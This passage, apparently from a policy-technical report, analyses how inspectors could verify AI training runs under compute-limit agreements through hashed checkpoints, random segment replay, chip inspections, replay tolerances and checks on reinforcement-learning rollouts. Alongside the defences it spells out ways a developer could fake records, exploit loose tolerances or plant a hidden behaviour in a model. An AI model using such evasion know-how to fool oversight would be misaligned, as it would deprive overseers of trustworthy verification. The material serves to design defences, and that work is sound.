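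| Who makes the hashes | What they cover | How the developer could still cheat | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The files it chooses to commit | Leave out a run, or describe one that never happened | Usable now |
| Chip firmware | Pieces of the weights, at random times | Tamper with chips, or use exempt ones | Needs secure firmware and a way to find the weights |
| Network taps | Traffic between servers | Hide work inside a server | Unproven at the speed of training traffic |

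Taps seem better than firmware for an agreement between rival states. Inspectors could add them to existing data centers, and each side could build its own, whereas firmware requires both sides to trust the chipmaker. Cankaya advises against trying to make complex chips that two rival states can both trust, noting that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on the problem and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Firmware may still be good enough for a government overseeing domestic companies.

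### How many segments to replay

Suppose that a share s of the segments is false and the inspector replays k of them, chosen at random. A single draw lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − s. All k draws do so with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

The true chance of detection is slightly higher because the inspector never draws the same segment twice. For a 95 percent chance of detection, (1 − s)ᵏ must be at most 0.05, so k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s).

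| Share of segments that is false | Draws for 95% detection | Draws for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A 95 percent chance of detecting a violation requires about 3/s samples, where s is the fraction of items that deviate. The required sample grows quickly as violations get smaller, but slowly as the desired confidence rises. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the same formula to sample numbers within a single training step, and find that 4,605 draws reduce the chance of missing a 1 percent deviation to 10⁻²⁰, only about 15 times as many draws as 95 percent detection requires.

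One percent of the Llama run is 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the training compute of GPT-3, so an inspector would have good reason to want 299 draws.

The number of draws needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the total number, so short segments save a lot of computation. The table applies 299 draws to the Llama example. It assumes that the run cost $100 million and that replaying a step costs as much as training it did.

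| Segments in the run | Share of the run replayed | Chip time | Replay cost | Hard disks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 330,000 H100-days | $30 million | $0.23 million | $30 million |
| 10,000 | 3% | 33,000 H100-days | $3 million | $2.3 million | $5.3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 3,300 H100-days | $0.3 million | $23 million | $23 million |

With 1,000 segments, a sealed cluster of 1,000 chips would need most of a year to finish the check. Because the inspector never draws the same segment twice, drawing 258 segments would be enough here, which shortens the check only a little. With 100,000 segments, the check takes a little over three days but needs a hundred times as much storage. The total cost is lowest at around 11,000 segments, close to the 10,000 that seemed reasonable based on storage alone.

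Shorter segments reduce the amount of replay needed only for violations that take up a fixed share of the run. Suppose the developer tampers with just ten steps, far apart, perhaps to plant a hidden behavior in the model. With 1,000 segments, 1 percent of them are false, and 299 draws will very probably include one. With 100,000 segments, only 0.01 percent are false, and 299 draws have a 3 percent chance of including one. The chance of detecting isolated tampering depends on how much of the run the inspector replays, even with short segments. Long segments help only if one altered step in 1,200 still leaves a visible difference at the end of the segment.

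A larger sample also gives an honest developer more chances to fail. If harmless differences cause one honest segment in 1,000 to fail, a check of 299 segments will produce at least one false alarm 26 percent of the time. An inspector who wants to draw hundreds of segments therefore needs a very reliable way to judge each one.

Once the chance of detection reaches 95 percent, more draws add little deterrence. Suppose a developer would keep its forbidden model even after exposure. A 95 percent chance of detection deters it if exposure would cause a loss of at least 1.05 times its gain. If detection were certain, the loss would still have to be at least equal to the gain.

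### Random draws or the largest changes

Jia and colleagues have the inspector measure how far the weights move between each pair of neighboring checkpoints, then replay the few segments with the largest moves in each epoch rather than a random sample. They reason that honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, so an unusually large one deserves attention. They also expect that someone forging a record with little computation will probably need a large jump somewhere, for instance to connect an invented history to a stolen model.

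If that kind of forger hides the jump in one of 1,000 segments, five random draws will find it 0.5 percent of the time, while an inspector who follows the rule and starts with the largest change should find it on the first try.

The developer can sort the segments too, so it knows before it commits which ones the inspector will replay. It can compute those honestly and put the false ones further down the list. Shavit notes that later researchers found false records that get past the original procedure. The developer can't predict a random draw this way, and Jia and colleagues themselves say that an inspector who draws enough segments at random can be confident in the result.

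The two methods work well together. In the Llama example with 10,000 segments, adding the 20 largest changes to 299 random draws would increase the amount of replay by about 7 percent. The developer would then have to avoid large jumps and would still face the random draw. To identify the largest changes, the inspector needs the distances between checkpoints, which the developer would have to disclose along with the hashes. Shavit suggests that a cryptographic proof could show that the distances are correct without revealing the weights.

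### How the formula held up in SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of network, none with more than about 500,000 weights. One detected signals in particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. Each segment was 50 steps long, and the checker replayed ten segments per run.

In some runs, the simulated cheater stopped training early and invented the rest. The share of these runs that passed was close to what the formula predicts:

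| Share of the run invented | Most that should pass | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent comes from the cats-and-dogs network, where 22 of 45 runs passed. Nguyen and colleagues traced each pass. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws included an invented segment, which looks like bad luck in a small sample. In the other, the checker drew a false segment, but the cheater had computed the first 35 of its 50 steps. The replayed weights were off by 58 percent of the distance the weights had moved during the segment, which was within the network's 65 percent tolerance. The formula assumes that every false segment fails on replay, which isn't true with such a loose tolerance.

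Other cheaters altered the gradients or mislabeled part of the data throughout training. Replay caught all of them, since every segment was false.

Ten draws are too few to reliably catch a run with only 10 percent invented. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 draws would catch at least 95 percent of such runs and take one to four seconds. But SciCheck as a whole takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again. Most of that time goes into a complete reference run, which the checker uses to set the tolerance and train the statistical detector. No inspector could afford a complete reference run for a frontier model, so the tolerance would have to be set another way, such as by replaying short segments that both sides accept as honest.

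SciCheck saves storage by drawing segments after each epoch and deleting the rest, but this creates a loophole. If the developer knows there will be ten draws, it can fabricate the rest of the run after the tenth without risk. On average, the last of k random draws comes 1/(k + 1) of the run before the end, which leaves about 9 percent of the run open to fabrication with ten draws and 3 percent with 29. The end of training is also a convenient time to cheat, because the model is already capable and no later training will undo the changes.

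Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding separately whether to sample each segment, using the same small probability for all of them. The number of segments sampled then varies from run to run, and past draws don't help predict future ones. For 29 expected draws and a run that is 10 percent false, the chance of detection is about 94 or 95 percent, almost the same as before. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that the developer should delete a stretch of the record only after the checks on it have passed.

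As described, SciCheck also doesn't require the segments to connect. A scientist could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. The inspector can close this gap without replay by checking that the hash of each segment's final weights equals the hash of the next segment's starting weights, and that the last segment's final hash matches the submitted model. In the Llama example, neighboring segments share a checkpoint, so only the comparison with the submitted model is needed.

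Nguyen and colleagues haven't built the ledger commitments in their design, and they tested only one way of inventing a run. None of the simulated cheaters built a record specifically to survive replay. The results therefore support the sampling formula only for plainly false segments on very small networks.

### How many chips to inspect

If chips log snapshots as Shavit proposes, inspectors need to read the logs of only some chips, because one incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a forbidden run. They would confirm each selected chip's serial number, copy the hashes and look for tampering, either in the data center or at a neutral site to which the developer sends the chips.

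Shavit's formula for the number of chips, n, to inspect in each period is

n ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x)] · (t / T), where x = (H / aTC) · (1 − e^(−ft))

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the compute limit in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day, C is the number of chips the developer owns, T is the length of the forbidden run in days, t is the time between inspections, and f is the number of snapshots per chip per day.

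The reasoning is the same as for segments. A forbidden run needs at least H/aT chips, so H/aTC is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The second factor is the chance that the chip logged at least one snapshot since the last inspection, which is 95 percent with monthly inspections and a snapshot every ten days. Multiplying the two gives x, the chance that inspecting one chip exposes the run. Inspectors visit n chips in each of T/t periods, so they miss the run with probability (1 − x)^(nT/t). Requiring this to be at most 1 − p and solving for n gives the formula.

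The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to visit each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if all the chips are H100s. The last three rows are projections for efficiently trained models of the given size.

| Size of run to catch | FLOP | Developer owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
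| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | – | 58 |

Large runs are much easier to catch because they involve more chips. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B and 10 million chips, the formula gives about 20,000 visits a year. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, since each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help the developer either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same.

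The formula's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit of H FLOP. A snapshot from the first H FLOP does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. To catch smaller violations, inspectors have to use a lower H in the formula and visit more chips.

Shavit also estimates the staff needed for a worldwide system. The estimate assumes 10 million chips (over five times the world's stock in 2022), each three times as fast as an H100. A 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere within 30 days would require 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, the system would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

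This number is sensitive to its assumptions. Twice as many chips, or chips twice as fast, would require twice as many inspectors. But Shavit assumes that a cheater uses every chip at full speed, whereas Meta got about 40 percent of the H100's nominal speed. At that rate, a forbidden run would occupy 2.5 times as many chips, and about 93 inspectors would be enough. The estimate also requires an accurate register of who owns every chip, and Shavit treats the whole world as one developer because a government could spread a run over several companies.

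The 232 inspectors would only examine chips. Each chip logs about three snapshots a month, so the inspectors would collect roughly 700,000 hashes a year, each needing a training record to explain it. Many hashes will belong to the same runs, but someone still has to sample and replay those runs. Catching a developer also requires both checks to succeed. If inspectors find a chip from the forbidden run 90 percent of the time, and replay then exposes the false record 95 percent of the time, the developer is caught in about 86 percent of cases.

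## Re-running a segment and judging whether it matches

The inspector replays each segment selected in the draw and decides whether the resulting weights are close enough to the declared checkpoint. The replay is ordinary training. Deciding what counts as close enough is harder, because two runs of the same segment rarely end with exactly the same weights, even when both follow the declared procedure.

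### One replay from start to finish

Suppose the draw lands on segment 412 of the 1,000 segments in the Llama example, which runs from step 493,200 to step 494,400. The developer opens the checkpoints at both ends, the batches in between and the settings for that stretch, and the inspector checks all of them against the hashes. The rest follows the procedure of Jia and colleagues:

1. Load the opening checkpoint, including the optimizer state and the state of the random number generator.
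2. Feed in the first committed batch, compute the gradient and update the weights with the recorded learning rate.
3. Do the same with the other 1,199 batches, in order.
4. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the declared closing checkpoint.
5. Accept the segment if the distance is no larger than a tolerance, δ, set before the check began.

If the draw also includes segment 413, the inspector starts from the declared checkpoint at step 494,400 rather than from the replayed weights, so small errors can't build up from one segment to the next.

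The replay takes as much arithmetic as the original segment, which is 3.8 × 10²⁵ / 1,000 = 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 running at 40 percent of its nominal speed does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the replay takes about 1,100 H100-days. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 26 hours, while the developer's 16,384 chips took 1.6 hours. At the original run's cost per operation, the replay would cost about $100,000. The cluster can't be very small, because each H100 has 80 GB of memory and a 5.7 TB checkpoint fills over 70 of them before the training needs any working space.

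The first segment needs an extra check because no earlier segment produces its opening checkpoint. Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the weights in each layer with the random distribution from which the developer says it drew them. Training quickly disturbs that distribution. In their experiments, the test detected a difference after an average of seven steps for one network and a single step for another, when both networks were still barely better than guessing. Shavit's short-seed rule would allow a stricter check.

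### Measuring the distance

A model with n weights is a list of n numbers. To compare two models, the inspector subtracts one list from the other and reduces the n differences to a single number. Jia and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

- ℓ₁ adds up the sizes of all the differences.
- ℓ₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is distance in the everyday sense.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single difference.
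- Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it ignores their overall size.

The result means little on its own, because larger models have more weights that can differ. They therefore divide it by a reference distance, d_ref. To find d_ref, they train two models of the same design on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of batches, and measure how far apart the finished models are. The normalized reproduction error is

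‖ε‖ = max over t of d(W(t+k), W′(t+k)) / d_ref

Here k is the number of steps in a segment, W(t+k) is the declared checkpoint at the end of the segment that starts at step t, and W′(t+k) is the replayed one. The maximum gives the error of the worst segment in the run. An error near 0 means the replay nearly reproduced the checkpoint, while an error near 1 means it ended as far away as a model that someone else trained independently. The tolerance must be above the largest honest error and below d_ref.

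They measured this for two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. Training took 200 passes through the data, or 78,000 steps. These are the errors for ResNet-20:

| Distance | Replaying one step at a time | Replaying the whole run at once | Whole run, with deterministic settings |
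|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| ℓ₂ | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Cosine | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |

Every replay used the same starting weights, batches and settings as the original, but repeating the whole run still produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. This is strong evidence for replaying short segments. When each segment was one pass through the data (390 steps), the error was even lower than in the last column.

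That column shows the effect of the deterministic settings in PyTorch, a common software library for training neural networks. These settings force some operations to run in a fixed way. They cut the error by around half for ResNet-20, but slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. For ResNet-50 they didn't reduce the error, probably because its randomness came mainly from operations the settings didn't cover.

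Dividing by d_ref can make a check look stricter than it is. Weights usually move much less in one segment than over a whole run, so a tolerance of even a tenth of d_ref might accept a segment with no training. Jia and colleagues also suggest a tighter rule, setting δ to the average size of a few weight updates. An inspector could instead compare the error with the distance the weights moved during the segment, as the SciCheck tests do. This comparison shows how much of the movement the replay failed to reproduce.

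### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format.

- Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1.
- Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503. At that size the format has room only for every 32nd whole number, so the result rounds back to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

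Both calculations follow the rules of computer arithmetic. A training step includes a vast number of such sums, and several things affect their order.

Software can make a re-run differ from the original. A kernel, the low-level routine for a single operation, splits a long sum among thousands of threads that run at the same time. If each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, tiny delays in fetching data from memory can change the order of addition from one run to the next. Different kernels for the same operation may also split the sum differently.

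The chip used for the replay also affects the result. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's matrix units add up 16 products, which Nvidia doesn't fully document. For 16-bit numbers, the A100 generation adds the first eight products to the running total, then the other eight. The H100 generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit during the addition. An inspector who replays an H100 run on A100s would get slightly different weights even with identical software.

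The hardware layout is a third source of differences, since it determines the order in which the chips combine their gradients at every step.

These differences can remain even when the software matches. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). Accuracy ranged from 89.9 to 90.7 percent. Repeated runs on one type of chip gave identical results, so the differences came from the hardware.

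The differences start in the last few digits but grow with the length of the segment. Slightly different weights produce a slightly different gradient, which changes the next weights a little more, and each step adds new rounding errors. Jia and colleagues prove that if the rounding at each step is treated as a small random disturbance, the entropy of training, a measure of its unpredictability, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of paths an honest run could take therefore grows exponentially.

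How fast two runs drift apart also depends on how stable the training is. With segments of 12 steps, the learning rate made little difference to the error until the researchers raised it to 1. Training then became unstable, and the error rose sharply.

### Accepting small differences

An inspector can accept any result that differs from the saved checkpoint by no more than an honest re-run could. That margin depends on the model, data, chips, learning rate and segment length, so someone has to measure it for each kind of run. Honest developers will fail if the tolerance is too tight, and a dishonest one can make small changes that pass if it is too loose.

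*OVIG*, a June 2026 scheme for checking companies that fine-tune models for clients, compares gradients rather than weights. After the replay, the inspector runs the same batch through the replayed and declared versions of the weights at the end of the segment and computes a gradient for each. If the weights are nearly the same, the gradients should be too.

To set the tolerance, someone first trains honestly for a short time, perhaps five segments, and replays those segments on several types of chip. The researchers used ten types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. For each weight, they recorded the largest difference in its gradient across the honest replays. They summarized these differences by percentile, from the median and the 90th percentile up to the maximum, and multiplied each value by three to set the limits. A segment passes only if its differences stay within the limits at every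 percentile, in both absolute and relative terms. Percentiles are more likely than a single overall distance to show a large change to a small group of weights.

Honest replays rarely failed. The researchers first tested the limits without the factor of three, calibrating them on 100 steps and checking the next 3,000. They did this for a language model, an image classifier, a text classifier and an image generator, and at most 0.43 percent of honest steps fell outside the limits. They also tested limits from one setup on another, this time with the factor of three. Changing the chip caused no false alarms, but when the limits were calibrated on a dataset of mathematics problems, 1.1 percent of honest segments from a general-instruction dataset failed.

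These rates are low for a single segment but too high for an inspection that draws 299:

| False alarms per honest segment | Chance that an honest developer fails at least one of 299 |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | 96% |
| 0.43% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.017% | 5% |

The chance falls to 5 percent only if no more than about one honest segment in 5,800 fails. Showing that a tolerance is this reliable would take roughly 17,500 honest replays without a failure. If the Llama run had 10,000 segments, that would mean redoing the entire run nearly twice. Inspectors will probably have to calibrate on much less evidence and accept that some honest segments will fail.

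The factor of three leaves more room for differences that arise in honest runs, and it weakened detection little in these tests. The simulated cheaters skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, calculated with fewer digits than declared or altered the input data. *OVIG* caught all of them. When the researchers checked every step separately, the cheaters' differences averaged between 700 and 2.4 million times the limit.

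They then tried a cheater that knew the limits and pushed the model toward chosen wrong answers as hard as the limits allowed. It targeted answers that the model had only narrowly got right, which were easy to change. None of these attempts worked. Against a check based on ℓ₂ distance between weights, with a tolerance calibrated in the same way, the same cheater succeeded more often as segments grew longer. For the language model, its success rate was 0 percent with one-step segments, 13 percent with 100 steps, 31 percent with 400 and 100 percent with 2,000. The 1,200-step segments in the Llama example fall in the range where the distance check did badly, which is another reason to prefer segments of 120 steps or to compare gradients. A later section explains other ways forgers can exploit a loose tolerance.

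Not counting calibration, the check added 14.3 percent to the computation when five inspectors each replayed 5 percent of the run in 2,000-step segments. The detection tests on the language model trained only about 25 million of its 4 billion weights, and the researchers did not consider attacks on the optimizer state. They also assumed that whoever calibrates the tolerance is honest. A rival state might calibrate on unusually noisy runs to get a looser limit, so both sides would have to take part in calibration.

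### Making both runs identical

If the replay matches the original bit for bit, the inspector doesn't need a tolerance. The inspector hashes the replayed checkpoint and compares the result with the hash the developer committed during training. Only exact replay lets inspectors compare hashes alone. The developer then has to open only the starting checkpoint of each segment, since the inspector needs just the hash of the closing one.

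The most direct method is to fix the order of every sum during training. In the tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, eight H100s divided a model's weights among them and fetched each layer when they needed it. The extra time rose with the length of the text in each training example:

| Length of text | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
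| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time goes into attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. When the chip computes the gradient for attention, many groups of threads add to the same totals, and the deterministic version makes them add one at a time in a fixed order. Fixing the order in ordinary matrix multiplication adds only about 0.8 percent, and communication between the chips adds almost no time in this setup.

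Communication becomes a problem when several chips share the calculation of a single layer, as they did for Llama 405B, because they have to add their partial results at every layer. Nvidia's fast method for doing this within a server isn't deterministic for messages above 128 MB. One deterministic alternative loses 64 percent of the bandwidth and the other loses 89 percent, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider unusable.

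By one estimate, losing 64 percent of bandwidth could add only 6 to 10 percent to each training step, or very little if the chips can keep calculating while the data is on its way. At the reduced speed, combining 100 MB takes about 0.6 milliseconds, less time than a large model needs to compute one layer. But nobody has measured the effect in a full training run. One proposal is to write a special routine for this operation, which could use a fixed order without losing speed because the operation always connects the same eight chips and handles messages of the same size.

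The inspector also has to reproduce the fixed order. For an exact match, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have to combine gradients in the same groups as the original 16,384 chips did, working through the groups in turn. It would also need chips of the same type, or software that imitates them.

Srivastava and colleagues had earlier found a way to get identical weights on different chips. The developer trains with more digits than the final model needs and rounds the result of each layer. This usually removes the differences, since they begin in the extra digits. Rounding fails to remove them when two chips get results on either side of a rounding boundary. If one gets 0.4999 and the other 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the inspector copies those decisions.

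This produced identical weights on all three types of chip, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the inspector's replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Even after compression, the GPT-2 log took up at least 18 MB per step of 512 tokens, or about 35 KB per token. At that rate, the log for Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would take up about 550 PB, nearly ten times the space for 10,000 full checkpoints. The true figure would be much higher, because a model over 3,000 times the size of GPT-2 has far more results to round. The inspector used only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step, but nobody has found a reliable way to predict which ones the inspector will need.

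Badash and colleagues' method places no burden on the developer. They used their findings about Nvidia's matrix units to write a program that simulates them on an ordinary processor. The inspector only needs to know which type of chip the developer used. In 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, the program's results matched those of the real chips exactly. It covers three generations of Nvidia chips and three number formats.

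They have not yet built this into a complete model, which would also require reproducing operations such as attention and the communication between chips. The program would be too slow to replay a whole segment on an ordinary processor. At a trillion operations a second, which is generous for this kind of imitation, it would need about a year to replay one step of the Llama run and 1,200 years for a 1,200-step segment. It could still help settle a dispute about a single matrix multiplication, and a version that runs on graphics chips would be faster.

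| Method | Cost to the developer | Are hashes enough? | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance based on gradients | No change to training | No | Up to 1 billion trained weights in a 4-billion-weight model |
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% more time, perhaps more if chips share layers | Yes | 7 billion weights on 8 chips |
| Rounding and logging | 20–40% more time and very large logs | Yes | 117 million weights |
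| Imitating the chip | No change to training | Yes, once it covers every operation | Single matrix multiplications |

Of the exact methods, deterministic training looks the most practical for large models. It would add about as much overhead as the rest of the check, but rival states might accept that because it would remove both false alarms from rounding and the room to cheat within a tolerance. Until someone shows that it works on thousands of chips, inspectors will have to rely on a tolerance, preferably one based on gradients.

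### What to do about a mismatch

A mismatch can have innocent causes even when both sides use deterministic training. A chip may have made an error without crashing, either in the original run or in the replay. The record may list the wrong software version or leave out a change in the hardware layout. The pattern of failures helps to tell these apart:

- An error during the replay should disappear when the inspector repeats it on other machines.
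- A missing setting should affect every segment that used it, and supplying the right one should fix them all.
- A rounding difference should be close to the tolerance and vary with the type of chip.
- A single chip error in the original run should affect one step, with correct training before and after it.
- False data or invented checkpoints should fail on every machine, and no setting in the record should explain them.

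A dishonest developer can imitate some of these patterns. It might change a single step on purpose and blame a faulty chip. If inspectors accept every such excuse, the threat of exposure loses much of its force. If they treat every mismatch as a violation, false accusations could soon destroy the agreement. The two sides therefore need to agree before the first inspection on what happens after a mismatch, with each stage costing more or revealing more than the one before. For the Llama example, the stages could look like this:

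1. The inspector repeats the replay on different chips. This costs about $100,000 for a 1,200-step segment, or $10,000 for a 120-step one.
2. The developer has a fixed time to explain the mismatch, using only files that it committed before the draw. Otherwise it could keep adjusting its settings until something matched.
3. Both sides look for the exact step where the results part.
4. The inspector draws more segments.
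5. If the mismatch remains unexplained, the inspector reports a violation.

Exact replay makes the third stage much easier. Srivastava and colleagues use a binary search. The two sides compare hashes at the middle of the disputed stretch, then repeat this on the half that contains the first difference. Eleven comparisons are enough to find one step among 1,200. The developer must have committed a hash of the weights at every step during training, but the hashes for the whole Llama run total only 38 MB.

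A third party can then settle the dispute by rerunning that one step, which takes about 22 H100-hours and costs around $80. This also protects the developer from an inspector who invents a mismatch, and the judge in this scheme can penalize either side. If the comparison allows a tolerance, the search is less conclusive because small differences are present from the first step.

Drawing more segments helps separate rare faults from systematic cheating. Suppose an honest run has one unexplained mismatch in every 5,000 segments, while a dishonest developer has falsified 1 percent of its run. Another 299 draws would turn up two or more mismatches about 80 percent of the time for the dishonest developer, but only 0.2 percent of the time for the honest one. With 10,000 segments in the run, the extra draws would cost about $3 million. They would be unlikely to expose a developer that had altered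 only a few steps, so the search for the exact step is still necessary.

*OVIG* has a much simpler rule. If a majority of the inspectors reject a segment, the company loses its payment and part of a deposit. This is reasonable for a commercial contract, because a company can raise its price to cover the risk of a false alarm. A state can't do the same with a false accusation of breaking a treaty, so it would want the chance to explain a mismatch first. An agreement should also limit how many unexplained faults a developer may report in a year. Otherwise, a developer could falsify one segment at a time and give the same excuse whenever an inspector found one.

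## Training that is hard to replay

Replay works best for a single dense model trained from random weights on a fixed dataset in one data center. Much current training differs from this in at least one way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their scheme for dense pre-training, the large first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave reinforcement learning, sparse models and multi-site training to later work, but acknowledge that the strongest models increasingly depend on the first two.

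### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, called rollouts, to a set of problems. A program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch.

Before training, the developer can commit to the inputs that determine the rollouts, but not to the rollouts themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list these inputs as the random seeds and settings for sampling, the starting weights and the scoring rule. If a trained model does the scoring, it needs its own training record. They recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can score the answers.

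During training, the developer would commit to each batch of rollouts before the inspector draws a sample. The inspector must then verify that the declared weights generated the rollouts and that the update used them. Otherwise, a developer could insert text from a forbidden dataset or a stronger secret model and declare it as the model's own output.

Just running a language model again on the same prompt often gives different text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. If a rounding difference changes one pick, everything after it can change too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 30 billion weights the same 1,319 math problems at three levels of server load and had it always pick the most probable token. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Load matters because the serving software chooses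 its low-level routines based on how many requests it is handling at once.

### Checking rollouts with fingerprints

An inspector can avoid this problem by checking the finished text instead of generating it again. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the machine that writes a rollout saves a fingerprint every 32 tokens. The fingerprint encodes the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. The inspector feeds the whole text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and tests whether the values match within a tolerance. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, so a trillion tokens of rollouts would need about 8 TB.

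In their tests on models with between 8 and 70 billion weights, the method always detected a different model, an altered prompt or lower numerical precision. It raised no false alarms, even when the checker used another type of chip.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used these fingerprints in a real run that trained a model with 32 billion weights on rollouts from outside contributors' unvetted computers. Making the fingerprints slowed generating rollouts by about 1 percent. Checking a random sample of each submission usually took less than a minute, and contributors who failed were penalized and expelled. A formula based on the contributor's address and the step number chose the problems, so contributors couldn't pick easy ones. The checks the paper lists for scores only confirm that the reported values fall within set bounds. An inspector would want to recompute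 the scores, which is easy when scoring means running tests on code.

INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that rollout checks are practical, but its contributors might cheat to save computing time, whereas a developer under an agreement might cheat to hide what it taught the model. A fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but Ong and colleagues concede that a provider can write the text with a different model. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check whether the chosen tokens have plausible probabilities under the declared model. This can expose text from a weaker model, but a developer might select outside text that looks probable enough to pass.

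Ong and colleagues also say that slight changes to the weights are much harder to detect. Each reinforcement learning update changes the weights very little, so the fingerprints may not distinguish the declared checkpoint from the one before it.

### Making rollouts exactly repeatable

Xin and colleagues instead make the model write the same text every time. Their software, Detent, holds constant the few choices of routine that would otherwise depend on server load, and samples tokens using a recorded seed. They tested 512 rollouts from each of three models, and every rollout replayed bit for bit under different loads.

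| | Fingerprints (TOPLOC) | Exact replay (Detent) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of speed when writing rollouts | About 1% | 8–16% |
| Setup for the check | Can use different chips | Must match the original |
| Largest model tested | 70 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
| Text from an undeclared model | Can pass | Fails if a fixed rule sets the seeds |

Exact replay is better for an agreement between rivals, because the weights, problem and seed allow only one rollout. The rule for seeds is essential, since a developer could otherwise try many seeds and keep the rollouts it liked. The record must also include the chip type, how the model is split across chips, the software version and Detent's settings.

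For a model with 8 billion weights, Xin and colleagues also made the trainer use the same routines as the sampling software. The trainer and sampler then computed identical probabilities for every token over 100 training steps. With ordinary software, they agreed exactly on only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of tokens. Identical probabilities should let an inspector score a rollout in one fast pass and still require an exact match.

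Developers have their own reason to want sampling software that matches the trainer exactly, because it can make training more stable. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two training runs of a sparse model with 30 billion weights. One used ordinary sampling software, and its average reward eventually fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The other used exactly matching software, and its reward reached 0.753. In a smaller model, however, a combination of existing statistical corrections came close to the exact version. Developers may prefer those corrections, which would stabilize training without making the rollouts any easier to verify.

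A verifier would need to check only a small sample of rollouts. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 rollouts per batch, so a run of 1,000 such batches would have about 4.1 million. As with segments, checking 299 random draws would very probably expose a developer that had falsified 1 percent of the run's rollouts. The developer would have to keep the weights used to generate each batch, which take up 62 GB per batch for a model of this size. Storing all 62 TB would require about $2,500 of hard disks at the price used earlier.

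### Replaying the update

Once the developer has committed to the rollouts, they are a fixed dataset, and the inspector can replay the updates from a checkpoint as in ordinary training. But the calculation has more inputs. In GRPO, a common method that INTELLECT-2 used in modified form, each token contributes this to the loss:

−min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

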